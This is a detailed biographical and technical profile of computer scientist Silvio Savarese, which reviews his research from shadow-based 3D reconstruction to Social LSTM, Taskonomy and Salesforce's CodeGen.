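# Silvio Savarese: from computer vision research to chief scientist of Salesforce

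## What did Savarese work on at Caltech and Michigan?

Silvio Savarese is an Italian-American computer scientist who specializes in computer vision and now works mainly on AI for businesses. They are executive vice president and chief scientist of Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records and running sales and support. Before that, they spent about two decades in universities, working mostly on the broad problem of how a computer can work out the three-dimensional world shown in flat pictures.

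| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1998 | First degree in electrical engineering, University of Naples Federico II |
| 2001, 2005 | Master's degree and PhD in electrical engineering, California Institute of Technology (Caltech) |
| 2005–2008 | Beckman fellow, University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign |
| 2008–2013 | Faculty member, University of Michigan |
| 2013–2021 | Faculty member, Stanford University |
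| Since April 2021 | Chief scientist, Salesforce; adjunct professor at Stanford |

Biographies differ on Savarese's rank at Michigan. The text of Stanford University's *Silvio Savarese, Associate Professor* describes a rise from assistant to associate professor there, but the page's list of appointments includes only assistant professor. A 2013 talk announcement, Georgia Tech's *Robotics Seminar Series*, gives the rank as associate professor with tenure. If that is right, Savarese gave up tenure to move to Stanford, where they were an assistant professor again until 2017. While at Caltech, Savarese also made an adventure game, *A Quiet Weekend in Capri* (2003), with their father, and the two released a sequel in 2007.

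Computer vision is the field that gets computers to work out what is in the world from images or video. One branch, 3D reconstruction, recovers the three-dimensional shape of an object or place from images. A photograph records the direction light came from but not how far it travelled, so a toy car close by and a real car down the road can fill the same pixels. Every reconstruction method needs another clue, such as a second viewpoint, an outline or the shading on a surface. Savarese's doctoral thesis, which the Caltech vision researcher Pietro Perona supervised, is about two such clues, shadows and mirror reflections.

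### Shadow carving

The first half of *Shape Reconstruction from Shadows and Reflections* (2005) builds on an older method, shape from silhouettes. In this method, lines running from the camera through an object's outline in a photograph form a cone that must contain the whole object. A photograph from another side gives a second cone, and the object must lie where the two overlap. With more views, the overlap shrinks toward the object's shape but always contains the object. The method is inexpensive and robust, and makers of low-end scanners had adopted it, but it fails to capture hollows.

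An empty bowl and a bowl filled to the brim with plaster have the same outline from every side, so a shape estimated from silhouettes alone would be the filled bowl, however many silhouettes were used. If a lamp shines on the empty bowl from the left and somewhat above, the left rim casts a shadow into the hollow, and a camera looking down sees a dark patch just inside the rim. In the filled estimate, that patch lies on a flat surface directly exposed to the lamp, so it should be bright.

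So the estimate is wrong. Because it is already too large, the program has to correct it by removing material, rather than adding more to block the lamp. It pushes the dark part of the lid down, along the camera's line of sight, until that part meets the ray of light that just grazes the rim. At that depth, the rim's shadow accounts for the darkness, so the wedge removed was air. Using another lamp or turning the bowl lets the program remove another wedge.

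Savarese proves that this never cuts into the object. Call the real object $R$ and the current estimate $\hat{R}$, and call the estimate conservative if it contains all of $R$. Let $V_o$ be the set of lines from the camera through every shadowed point it can see. Let $V_L$ be the set of lines from the lamp through the contradictory part of the estimate, the part that faces both lamp and camera and yet looks dark. The volume to remove is the overlap

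$$V_C = V_o \cap V_L \cap \hat{R}$$

and the theorem is that $\hat{R}$ minus $V_C$ is still conservative, provided the object's surface is smooth (or the program can at least spot the sharp edges). The proof goes by contradiction. Suppose some piece of the real object lay inside $V_C$. Nothing stands between the lamp and that volume, so light would reach the piece, and the camera would see a bright spot where it in fact sees shadow. The piece might escape the camera by hiding behind another piece. But then the piece in front is inside $V_C$ as well, and the same argument applies to it.

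Earlier methods for getting shape from shadows needed the exact edges of each shadow, which are hard to find where light fades slowly into dark. They also mostly recovered reliefs, which have a front but no back. Shadow carving only requires that whatever the program labels as shadow really is shadow. If the program misses some shadow, it carves too little, but the guarantee still holds. But when Savarese deliberately enlarged the shadows on a simulated sphere, so that the labels covered lit areas too, the program cut into the sphere, and cut deeper with each further image.

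Savarese first tested shadow carving on simulated objects, whose shapes and shadows are known exactly. One was a cube with a cavity in one side. With 24 camera views and 4 lamps, the method removed material from the cavity and trimmed the flat sides, but it left visible artifacts. With the same settings, it only partly hollowed out a more complicated block with a lopsided cavity. With 72 views and 8 lamps, it emptied that cavity almost completely.

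To scan real objects, Savarese built a table-top rig from a turntable, a digital camera and halogen lamps. On the first full turn, a lamp behind the object cast its shadow onto a translucent panel, which gave clean outlines. On the second, the panel was removed and lamps around the camera lit the object one at a time. The subjects were a vase and small sculptures of a dog and a fireman. Compared with cross-sections from a laser scanner, the models of the dog and the fireman were visibly more accurate than silhouettes alone could make them, but most hollows were only partly carved. The vase had the worst result because its edges were soft, light bounced around inside its hollows and parts of it were dark, so the program could reliably identify very few shadows. The cross-sections are decent evidence that the guarantee holds with a real camera and that shadows help. But Savarese gives no overall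 error figure for any of the three objects, so a buyer of such a scanner would not know how many millimetres of error to expect. Savarese said the intended user was someone on a small budget who wants a model that looks right.

Savarese's collaborators on this work included Holly Rushmeier and Fausto Bernardini, who share an IBM patent with him on capturing silhouettes. In 2002, Caltech gave him its Walker von Brimer award for outstanding research initiative.

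### Mirrors, and people looking at mirrors

Most scanners fail on polished surfaces because the camera records the reflected surroundings, and the reflection shifts whenever the camera moves. The second part of the thesis describes how to measure such surfaces from the distortion of the reflection.

Savarese studied how much of a curved mirror's shape can be recovered from one photograph of a checkerboard reflected in it, when the checkerboard's size and position are known. The mirror bends and stretches the reflected lines in a way that depends on its shape. The position of one reflected corner isn't enough to recover the shape, because a near mirror at one tilt and a farther mirror at another tilt would send the same corner to the same pixel. Savarese counts eight unknowns in the shape at such a point, up to its third derivative: one for distance, three for curvature, and four for how the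 curvature changes. The directions of three reflected lines crossing at the point determine the distance, and therefore the tilt, but they determine the curvature only up to one unknown number. The directions and local stretching of just two lines determine all eight unknowns.

With three lines, the thesis reports that 12 reconstructed points on a flat mirror about 50 cm from the camera lay on average half a millimetre from the true plane, with a spread of just over a millimetre. The estimated radius of a 6.5 cm mirrored sphere averaged 6.8 cm, and individual estimates varied by about a tenth of the radius. With two lines and their stretching, the base of a shiny teapot measured 13.10 cm across, compared with 13.16 cm by caliper. These results are good for one camera and a printed pattern, but Savarese matched the pattern to its reflection by hand for the first method, and tested the recovery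 of the last four unknowns only in simulation.

All of this requires a known pattern in a known place. People looking at a silver vase rarely know its surroundings that exactly, and without that knowledge its shape is mathematically ambiguous. So Savarese, Perona and Fei-Fei Li, who was also in Perona's group at the time, tested how well people can judge shape from reflections alone.

Ten subjects looked at 144 photographs, each showing a patch of a spherical, cylindrical or saddle-shaped mirror. The mirror reflected one of six regular patterns, which the subjects had seen beforehand. Each patch had an irregular border, so subjects couldn't identify the shape from the mirror's outline. They saw each picture for one second and, in a separate trial, for five, and pressed one of three keys to answer. They were right about 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the longer viewing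 time made no significant difference. Showing them where the patch sat within the three possible outlines helped slightly, but also showing them where the pattern stood didn't improve their answers significantly further.

The subjects often made the same mistakes. For 29% of the pictures, at least eight of the ten chose the same shape, often the wrong one. Savarese reports that independent answers would produce such agreement in only 0.05% of pictures. The figure is nearer 2% or 3% by a plain binomial calculation, which is still far below 29%. Savarese guesses that people match a reflection to a few stock patterns and read it as a texture painted on the surface.

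Roland Fleming and colleagues had found the opposite, that people see the shape of mirrored objects readily. Savarese replies that the objects in that study were more complex and offered other clues, such as outlines and tight bends where reflections bunch up. That seems plausible, but Savarese also concedes that the simple geometric patterns in the Caltech pictures look like wallpaper, and that reflections of a real room might have worked better. The safest reading is that a patch of reflection by itself is a weak clue, at least when it reflects a regular pattern.

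### From shapes to scenes

During the Illinois fellowship, Savarese's main work shifted to recognition, though Savarese remained interested in mirrors and analysed the one painted in a Hans Memling diptych. Starting in 2007, Savarese and Li published a series of papers on recognising a category of object, such as cars, from any side and working out which way the object faces.

At Michigan, Savarese developed this into a research programme. In the abstract that Georgia Tech printed, Savarese argued that researchers had long treated recognising objects and reconstructing space as separate problems, and that this weakened both. A recognition program lists labels but makes mistakes that even a rough knowledge of the layout would rule out, while a reconstruction program produces accurate geometry without labels. Savarese wanted one model to do both, which is the core of scene understanding, the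 task of working out which objects and people an image contains, where they are in space and how they relate.

The clearest product of that idea came from work with the doctoral student Sid Yingze Bao. It builds on structure from motion, the standard way to recover geometry from a set of photographs. Software finds the same small features, such as a window corner, in several pictures, then solves for the camera positions and 3D points that together best account for where those features appear. *Semantic Structure from Motion* (Bao and Savarese, 2011) adds objects to this calculation. The program searches for the most probable combination of camera positions, points, and objects, including each object's category, place and orientation.

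Each side of the calculation helps the other. If a car shows its front in one photograph and its flank in the next, the camera must have moved about a quarter of the way round it, even if the two pictures share few matching corners. The geometry also helps to rule out false detections. A shop sign mistaken for a pedestrian, for example, tends to have no position in space that agrees with the other photographs, so its probability drops. Bao and Savarese tested the method on street scenes with cars, on pedestrians and on office desks, and compared it with detecting objects in one image at a time. A follow-up that modelled how objects and points interact won a best student paper award at a 2011 robotics workshop, according to the University of Michigan's *Publications*, and a 2012 version added regions such as stretches of road or wall.

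Savarese and Derek Hoiem, a computer scientist at Illinois, surveyed the wider field in *Representations and Techniques for 3D Object Recognition and Scene Interpretation* (2011), a short book on getting 3D objects and scenes from still images. That year the US National Science Foundation gave Savarese a CAREER award, its grant for promising early-career faculty, for research on getting machines to interpret 3D scenes. The Michigan group also worked on two problems that Savarese returned to at Stanford: tracking several people at once from a moving camera, and classifying what a group of people was doing from how its members stood and moved relative to one another.

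### Construction sites

Savarese's most directly useful work at Michigan began on a building site. Mani Golparvar-Fard, a doctoral student in civil engineering at Illinois, was working for Turner Construction on a dining hall where workers took between 250 and 500 photographs every day, as Wood recounts in *4D Augmented Reality Creates Graphic View of Progress*. The photographs were kept as records, but Golparvar-Fard saw that they could also be used to check whether the job was on schedule. Savarese and Feniosky Peña-Mora, a civil engineer who later became dean of engineering at Columbia University, jointly directed the research for Golparvar-Fard's 2010 thesis on a system for doing this.

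They called it D4AR, for four-dimensional augmented reality, the fourth dimension being time. First, structure from motion turns one day's photographs into a cloud of 3D points and works out where each picture was taken, without GPS. Photographs from later dates add further clouds, which build up a history of the site. Second, the software lines the cloud up with the building information model, a digital 3D plan in which every column and wall is a separate item. The team has linked this plan to the construction schedule, so it shows what should be standing on any given date. Third, the software compares the cloud with the plan and colours the plan green where work is ahead of schedule and red where it is behind. LIDAR Magazine's *D4AR4 Dimensional Augmented Reality* (2012) describes an example in which 160 two-megapixel photographs were enough to reconstruct a site and flag a late column.

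Golparvar-Fard, Peña-Mora and Savarese (2009) reported preliminary results from three projects under way. They published a fuller account in the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Journal of Construction Engineering and Management* in December 2011, and it won the journal's best paper award for that year. The award note, *Best Paper Award 2011* (2012), says that the three researchers carried out seven case studies and checked their results with error measurements on two of them, but it doesn't give the size of the errors. It also says that the main obstacle to using the system immediately was computing time, because processing the images could easily take longer than most construction projects could allow.

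Wood gives a more optimistic account, in which a worker uploads photographs and a server returns the state of the job within seconds. The two accounts may describe different steps, since adding a few pictures to an existing model takes much less work than building one. Turner tried the system on the World Trade Center Transportation Hub in New York. At the time of Wood's article, the company was still testing whether the system would scale before using it on all its projects.

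In 2013 Savarese received the society's J. James R. Croes Medal, which is awarded for a notable paper in any of the society's journals, as Welding explains in *Kareem and Spence to Receive 2015 Croes Medal*. Stanford University lists the medal without naming the paper. It may have been the prize-winning 2011 article, but there is at least one other candidate. The society's *Journal of Computing in Civil Engineering* had accepted a second D4AR article by the same three authors, on automatic progress monitoring.

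Golparvar-Fard, Peña-Mora and Savarese set up a company, Vision Construction Monitoring LLC, to sell the system. LIDAR Magazine described the company in January 2012 as about to launch, but it is unclear what became of it. The research was mainly commercialized through a different company, Reconstruct, which dates from 2016. Its founders were Golparvar-Fard, Hoiem and a third Illinois professor, Tim Bretl, according to the University of Illinois' *Reconstruct Revolutionizes Construction Sector with Computer Vision and AI*. Savarese was not a founder. According to *Entrepreneurship and Technology Translation*, from Golparvar-Fard's RAAMAC Lab, D4AR is the research behind Reconstruct's product, and the company has raised more than $31 million in venture funding and been used on thousands of projects worldwide.

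## What did Savarese's group at Stanford build?

When Savarese moved to Stanford in 2013, most of the group's papers were about the geometry of objects and rooms, such as which way a car faces or where the walls of a cluttered room are. The group continued this work in papers such as *3D-R2N2* (2016), which describes a network that recovers an object's 3D shape from one or more photographs. But more and more of the group's papers dealt with people walking through such spaces, and then with robots acting in them. Geometry alone isn't enough for either. A robot can't tell from a perfect 3D model of a corridor whether the person coming toward it will step left or right, and a camera can't measure how hard a peg is pressing on the edge of a hole.

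### Predicting where people will walk

Since the 1990s, a standard way to model a crowd had been the social force model, in which a destination pulls each person forward and other people push them away. Researchers wrote the formulas for these forces by hand. *Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel et al., 2016) instead learned the behaviour from recordings. Alexandre Alahi and Kratarth Goel led the team, which included Savarese and his spouse, Fei-Fei Li.

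An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a small neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. Here each step is 0.4 seconds, and the hidden state is a list of 128 numbers. Every walker gets a copy of the network with the same learned settings, so the program can add a copy for each person who comes into view.

Suppose Ann and Ben are walking toward each other down the middle of a corridor. When the forecast begins, they are eight metres apart and each is moving at 1.25 metres per second. The gap shrinks by a metre per time step, so they will collide after eight time steps unless someone turns. An ordinary LSTM that receives only Ann's past positions has no information about Ben, so it would probably predict that Ann walks straight through him.

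Social LSTM lays a grid over the floor, centred on Ann, and puts Ben's hidden state from the previous step into the square where Ben is standing. If two people are in the same square, it adds their numbers together. For person $i$, the contents of square $(m,n)$ at time $t$ are

$$H_i^t(m,n) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \mathbb{1}_{mn}[x_j^t - x_i^t,\; y_j^t - y_i^t]\; h_j^{t-1}$$

where $N_i$ is the set of neighbours, $h_j^{t-1}$ is neighbour $j$'s hidden state, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{mn}$ is 1 if that neighbour is in the square and 0 otherwise. If Ben is still too far away to be on the grid, it stays empty.

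Ann's network combines the grid with Ann's own position and outputs five numbers that describe an oval patch of floor where she is likely to be at the next step. Two numbers give the oval's centre, two give its spread and one gives its tilt. Ben's network does the same, using a grid that contains Ann. Once the recorded positions run out, the program uses its own predictions as input and repeats the process.

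Training adjusts the model's settings so that the places where people really went become more probable. Nobody programs in a rule about giving way. If people in the recordings tend to step aside when someone is heading straight for them, the model comes to use Ben's hidden state, which reflects his position, speed and direction, as a cue to bend Ann's predicted path early.

Alahi and colleagues divided two public collections of pedestrian recordings, ETH and UCY, into five sets, then trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation. The program used 3.2 seconds of each person's path to predict the next 4.8. Its average error was about 30% lower than that of the social force model, and about two-thirds lower on the curved parts of paths. But its error at the end of the forecast was no better, at 0.61 against 0.60 for the social force model. Alahi and colleagues therefore overstate the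 improvement in the abstract on the conference's website, where they claim more than 42% over previous methods. In the paper's own abstract, they claim only to beat the best existing methods on some of the data.

They also tried a simpler version, in which the grid records the neighbours' positions but not their hidden states. Its average error was 0.28, compared with 0.27 for the full method. So most of the gain came from knowing where other people were, although hidden states helped more in the crowded UCY scenes.

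### The re-run

Two years later, Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018) retested Social LSTM on the same collections in *Social GAN* and got much worse results. Alahi, Li and Savarese worked on both papers, so the team was partly checking its own work. The table gives errors for 4.8-second forecasts, averaged over the five sets. The 2018 figures are in metres.

| Method | Average error, 2016 | Final error, 2016 | Average error, 2018 | Final error, 2018 |
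|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Social force model | 0.39 | 0.60 | – | – |
| LSTM that ignores neighbours | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.52 |
| Social LSTM | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 1.54 |
| Social GAN, one guess | – | – | 0.74 | 1.54 |
| Social GAN, best of 20 guesses | – | – | 0.58 | 1.18 |

In the re-run, Social LSTM did no better than an LSTM that ignores neighbours. The average errors in the two papers aren't strictly comparable, because the 2016 paper defines its average as a mean squared distance. But the final errors are plain distances in both papers, and Social LSTM's final error more than doubled in the re-run.

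Gupta and colleagues suggest that the original did better because it was first trained on simulated crowds, which they didn't use. The 2016 paper mentions using simulated crowds only to choose the network's settings. I doubt this is the whole explanation, because the straight-line forecast also got much worse, and it needs no such training. The re-run's straight-line error at 3.2 seconds, 0.98, is almost the same as the 2016 figure for 4.8 seconds. The two teams' straight-line methods differed somewhat, but they may also have measured the errors differently. Either way, the evidence that sharing hidden states makes forecasts more accurate is much weaker than it looked in 2016.

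*Social GAN* also allows for more than one plausible path. Ann can pass Ben on the left or the right, but a single oval patch has to cover both options, so its centre tends to fall between them, where Ben is. Gupta and colleagues instead had one network generate many possible paths, while a second was trained to distinguish generated paths from recorded ones. The first network generated 20 paths for each scene, and an extra part of the training penalised only the one closest to the recorded path, so the other 19 could follow different routes.

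They tested a case much like Ann and Ben's, drawing 300 predictions from each of two versions of the program. The version that shared no information between walkers predicted a collision, while the one that did predicted that both people would give way to the right. Yet this second version had a slightly higher average error on the real recordings, 0.61 metres against 0.58, so distance from the recorded path is evidently a poor measure of whether a forecast makes social sense.

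Social GAN's headline accuracy score of 0.58 comes from choosing the best of 20 guesses after seeing where the person went, which a robot in a corridor can't do. When a version trained without the 20-guess penalty made a single guess, it was no more accurate than the older methods. Social GAN's advantage in speed is clearer. Social LSTM took 2.61 seconds to compute a 4.8-second forecast, so more than half of the forecast was out of date by the time it was ready. The sharing version of Social GAN took 0.15 seconds.

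Researchers are still modifying the 2016 design. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes that Social LSTM sometimes predicts paths on which people collide, and argues for explicitly training it to avoid collisions. The group's *Structural-RNN*, by Ashesh Jain, Amir Zamir, Savarese and Ashutosh Saxena, won the best student paper award at the 2016 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's main annual meetings.

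### JackRabbot

Such forecasts would be useful to JackRabbot, a self-driving cart the group built to deliver mail, food and other small items. According to the Stanford Vision and Learning Lab's *Introducing JackRabbot*, it was designed for pedestrian spaces and had a top speed of five miles per hour. Quartz reported that it was about a metre high and debuted in March 2015. To collect examples of how people share a path, the team flew a drone over the Stanford campus and recorded hours of video. In ASME's *The Self-Driving Automaton*, Savarese said that pedestrians and cyclists rely on subtle cues to pass close to each other, mostly without accidents.

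In September 2018 the lab unveiled JackRabbot 2, a robot with an arm and a face. Savarese, who led the project, wanted it to travel from one point to another without bumping into things and to take account of the social side of moving among people.

How far the team got is less clear. Quartz described the first robot as already making regular trips across campus and judging right-of-way. But Kubota reported in *Stanford’s JackRabbot 2* (Stanford News, 2018) that the researchers were still gathering data for the algorithm that would guide the second robot's socially aware navigation, and hoped to try deliveries on campus.

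The best-documented result is *JRDB* (Martín, Patel and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 64 minutes of recordings from the robot's cameras, laser scanners and other sensors, made at 30 places on a university campus. The robot was moving in 32 of the 54 sequences and standing still in the rest. Human labellers drew boxes around the people and followed each person over time, producing more than 3,500 tracks. Earlier datasets of this kind mostly came from cars on roads, so this one filled a gap, particularly indoors. The accompanying benchmark measures how well software finds and follows people, not how politely the robot behaves, so the evidence that JackRabbot was polite is mostly anecdotal.

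### Taskonomy

Computer vision includes many separate tasks, such as estimating how far away everything in a picture is, finding edges, and naming the type of room. Researchers usually trained a network from scratch for each task, and each network needed its own large supply of labelled pictures. In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) measured which tasks help a network learn which others. Savarese and Amir Zamir worked on this with Leonidas Guibas, also at Stanford, and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, among others.

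They chose 26 tasks and assembled 4 million indoor images from about 600 buildings, with an answer for every task on every image. They computed many of the answers from 3D models of the buildings and took others from existing recognition programs. The main experiments used only 120,000 images for training because adding more no longer changed the results.

In the first of the method's four steps, the team trained a separate network for each task. Each network had a large encoder, which turns a picture into a compact description, and a smaller decoder, which turns that description into an answer.

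Second, they froze an encoder, such as the one for depth, and trained a very small network to solve another task from its descriptions. The other task might be finding surface normals, the direction each surface faces. The small network got at most 16,000 images, so if it succeeded, the depth encoder must already have captured the necessary information in an easily usable form. The team also tried combining several encoders. In all, they trained about 3,000 of these small networks, using 47,886 hours of graphics processor time, or about five and a half years on one processor.

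Third, they put the results on a common scale. An error in estimating depth and an error in naming a room have different units, so the team compared sources by how often each one won. For a given target task, the comparison between sources $i$ and $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\text{share of test images on which } i \text{ does better}}{\text{share on which } j \text{ does better}}$$

If depth beats edges on 80% of the images, the ratio is 4. A standard calculation (the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios) then gives each source a single score.

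Fourth, the user sets a limit on how many tasks to train from scratch with full labels. An optimisation program then chooses those tasks, and which of them each remaining task should borrow from, to maximise the total score.

For one set of ten tasks, this plan needed about two-thirds less labelled data than training each network separately, with nearly the same performance. It also beat randomly chosen plans by a wide margin. One surprising result was that transfer worked better from surface normals to depth than from depth to normals, even though normals are mathematically easy to calculate from depth.

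The saving is real, but only for people who reuse the map, because the team needed labels for every task and all that processor time to make it. Zamir and colleagues also checked whether the map was specific to indoor pictures by testing two target tasks, recognising objects and recognising types of scene, on two other image collections. The ranking of source tasks was largely the same, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.86. I would trust the map less for the three tasks about camera position and movement, because the original networks for those tasks beat an informed guess on only 60% to 76% of images.

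*Taskonomy* won the best paper award at CVPR 2018, according to the Computer Vision Foundation. Its authors thought at the time that building one network for so many tasks was infeasible. The field has since moved toward such networks. *VGGT*, the best paper at CVPR 2025, describes a single network that estimates camera positions, depth and 3D points together.

### Vision and touch

People use sight to bring a key to a lock, and touch to get it in. In *Making Sense of Vision and Touch* (2018), a team led by Michelle Lee and Yuke Zhu taught a robot arm to combine the two senses to push a peg into a hole. Their co-authors included Jeannette Bohg, Li and Savarese.

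The robot had a fixed camera, a force sensor at its wrist, and sensors that reported the position and speed of its hand. A network compressed all of this into 128 numbers. To train it, the team needed examples with known answers but didn't want people to label them, so they chose three questions that the robot's own recordings could answer:

- Given the robot's next movement, how will the picture change?
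- Will the hand be touching something a moment later?
- Do this picture and this force reading come from the same moment?

Collecting the data took 90 to 120 minutes. The team then froze that network and used reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries things and receives a score, to train a much smaller network to choose movements. The score rose as the peg got closer to the hole, lined up with it and went in. Because the small network contained only 3% of the system's adjustable numbers, about five hours of practice on the real robot was enough. The small network chose a direction and distance 20 times a second, and a conventional controller turned each choice into forces at the joints.

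In simulation, the full system pushed a square peg all the way in on nearly 80% of attempts. With vision, touch or both removed, the rate was below 5%. The version without touch got the peg into the hole about half the time but rarely to the bottom, so the camera was often sufficient for finding the hole, and the force readings mattered most after that.

The team then trained a real arm with round, triangular and semicircular pegs, tested each for 100 attempts, and reported success rates similar to those in simulation. The arm typically slid the peg over the surface until it found the hole. The system trained on the triangular peg also inserted square and hexagonal pegs more than 60% of the time, with no further practice. The arm recovered when the researchers pushed it or blocked the camera, but they give no success rates for those tests.

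This is good evidence that one learned summary of sight and touch can work for several peg shapes, but it doesn't yet show that a robot can assemble things. The gap around the pegs was about 2 mm, wider than in many machined parts, and the robot chose only where to move its hand, not how to tilt it. The score used in training also depended on knowing exactly where the hole was. The team used only simulation to compare the full system with the versions missing a sense.

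The paper won the best conference paper award at the 2019 International Conference on Robotics and Automation, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *ICRA 2019 Best Paper Award Recipients Announced* (2019). Many robotics groups now start from large models trained on images, text and recordings of many robots, rather than training a small network from scratch for one job.

### Offices and a startup

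Savarese was Stanford's first Mindtree Faculty Scholar, according to the Stanford Computational Vision and Geometry Lab. Savarese also directed the SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research, a partnership between Stanford's AI lab and Toyota that helped fund Social LSTM. Biographies differ on the dates.

Savarese became an associate editor of the journal *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in January 2016 and was general chair of the International Conference on 3D Vision that year. In 2020, Savarese was a program chair of CVPR, a role that includes appointing the committee that picks the best paper. Savarese was also involved in the startup Aibee.

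## Why did Savarese move to Salesforce, and what has the research group produced?

The chief scientist's post at Salesforce fell vacant in 2020, when Richard Socher left to start the search engine You.com. Socher had arrived in 2016, when Salesforce bought his earlier startup MetaMind, and the company set up its research group shortly afterwards. The group's wide-ranging projects included the AI Economist, which used reinforcement learning to design tax policy. When Socher announced his departure in July 2020, VentureBeat asked who would succeed him, but a Salesforce spokesperson gave no name. Savarese took the post in April 2021.

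Savarese explained the move in an October 2022 Salesforce interview, *‘We’re Interested in Huge Leaps’*. They had come to want to work on things that can change people's lives, and at Salesforce their research could go into products that customers would use immediately. They also said that major progress in AI now takes a lot of computing power and business data, and that Salesforce had both. Savarese's research had begun to shift from images to language before the move, prompted by questions about human behaviour, such as how a machine could tell that people eating in a picture were having Christmas dinner.

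This was a company interview, so it was unlikely to say much about pay or anything Savarese disliked about Stanford. The group's later work also supports the point about computing power better than the point about data. Its best-known early model needed hardware that few institutions could afford, but it was trained on public text and code. Salesforce said it trained its 2026 model for business records on artificial data instead of its customers' own.

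### The group and its people

PCQuest reported that the research team had 100 people in 2022. A year later, Salesforce as a whole had more than 1,500 machine learning engineers and data scientists, according to an interview Salesforce (2023) published with Clara Shih, its new head of AI. If both figures are about right, more than nine in ten of the company's AI specialists worked outside Savarese's group.

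Savarese still leads the group. Salesforce's *A Global Voice in AI* names three people who run its operations: Itai Asseo (incubation and brand strategy), Audrey Cook (research operations) and Sridhar Raghavan (product management). Savarese also still publishes with the researchers. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, reports experiments on AI agents that bargain with one another. The article came out on 4 December 2026.

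Caiming Xiong and Junnan Li stand out among Savarese's collaborators. Xiong was the last-named author on CodeGen, the group's programming model, and that position usually goes to a senior researcher. Li worked on models that combine pictures and language. An unsigned directory of AI labs, labindex's *Salesforce*, lists Li among the group's people and BLIP-2 (2023) among the group's main results. BLIP-2 connects an existing image network to an existing language model by training only a small network between them, so it needs much less training than a large model built from scratch.

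### CodeGen

CodeGen is a family of language models that write computer programs from instructions in plain English. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in the paper *CodeGen*, which Savarese and seven others wrote. The models come in four sizes, with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Like other language models, CodeGen learns by predicting the next word or symbol in a text. The team trained it in three stages and kept a version from each:

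1. A general English collection of 825 gigabytes, of which about 8% was code.
2. Openly licensed code in six programming languages.
3. A large set of Python programs, collected from the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2021.

The models learned to follow instructions without being given a set of English requests paired with correct programs. Nijkamp and colleagues think this ability came mainly from programmers' comments. A programmer often writes a line of English, such as "sort the names", directly above the code that does it, so a model that learns to predict what follows such comments also learns, in effect, to carry out requests. Many programs have no comments and some comments are wrong, so the team argues that learning this way took large models and a lot of data.

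The more original part of the work was having the user build a program over several turns. For example, to turn the address abc.xyz@example.com into the name "abc xyz", a user could first ask for code that finds the address in a text, then for code that removes everything from the @ sign onward, then for code that replaces the dot with a space and prints the result. At each turn, the model receives all the earlier instructions and the code it has already written. At the end, the computer joins the pieces and runs them as one program.

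To test this, four of the authors wrote 115 problems, each with at least three steps, none of which revealed the whole task. Each problem had five test cases, and a program passed a case if it printed the right answer. The team also used HumanEval, an existing set of 164 Python problems in which the model gets the whole description at once. HumanEval's usual score is the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts passes every test. The CodeGen rows below are for the Python versions.

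| Model | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 100 attempts | Multi-turn problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters (open) | 11.6% | 27.7% | 18.9% |
| CodeGen, 6.1 billion (open) | 26.1% | 65.8% | 43.5% |
| CodeGen, 16.1 billion (open) | 29.3% | 75.0% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI's Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% | – |
| OpenAI's code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 92.1% | 59.9% |

The largest CodeGen model roughly matched the 12-billion-parameter Codex. It was well behind the newer code-davinci-002, even on problems that Salesforce's researchers had written. But OpenAI kept its models closed, and no other open model came close to Codex at the time. Nijkamp and colleagues released both the trained models and the training software, which was probably CodeGen's most useful contribution to other researchers.

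The models scored higher when the team split a task into steps. When the team combined the same instructions into one prompt, the largest model's score fell from 47.3% to 38.7%, and the 6.1-billion model's from 43.5% to 28.5%. On easy problems, however, the two largest models did equally well either way.

The team's explanation is that a model understands short instructions better. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so a lower figure means more predictable text. For the largest model, it averaged about 8 when the steps came separately and 10 when they came together. This is weak evidence about understanding, because a block of instructions with no code in between is unusual text and would be harder for any model to predict. People also don't normally write a single request that way, so the comparison may exaggerate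 the benefit of giving the steps separately.

Savarese described something more ambitious to reporters. In PCQuest's account, the user asks for a program, the AI asks for clarification, and the two go back and forth. The benchmark didn't test this because its instructions were all written in advance, so the model never asked a question and the simulated user never reacted to a mistake.

One early use of CodeGen inside Salesforce was for data scientists working in Tableau, the company's data analysis software. Savarese gave the example of asking for a page with a button that computes an average, then for more buttons to compare one customer's data with another's. TechTarget's *Salesforce CodeGen lead discusses AI-generated programming* also suggests using CodeGen to explain unfamiliar code and translate it between programming languages. Nijkamp and colleagues warned that the generated programs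 might have security flaws, and that nobody should use the models in applications before dealing with those risks.

These scores are now out of date. CodeGen wrote short pieces of code and could not run them to find errors. Today's coding agents edit whole projects, run the programs and correct their own errors, and they often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that developers could build on Salesforce's platform with agents from any vendor, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a newer product that shares its name with the 2021 model.

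### Merlion and the CRM benchmark

Merlion is open-source software for time series, which are measurements taken one after another, such as a server's response time every minute. Savarese told TechTarget that it was meant to anticipate complicated failures in computing infrastructure, find their causes and work out how to fix them. Salesforce's engineers used it to keep the company's systems running, but Savarese did not say how many failures it had caught. The group has continued this line of work. In *Introducing GIFT-Eval-CTX*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), including Savarese and Li, announced an open benchmark of how well forecasting models use outside information, for example the date of a holiday when predicting sales.

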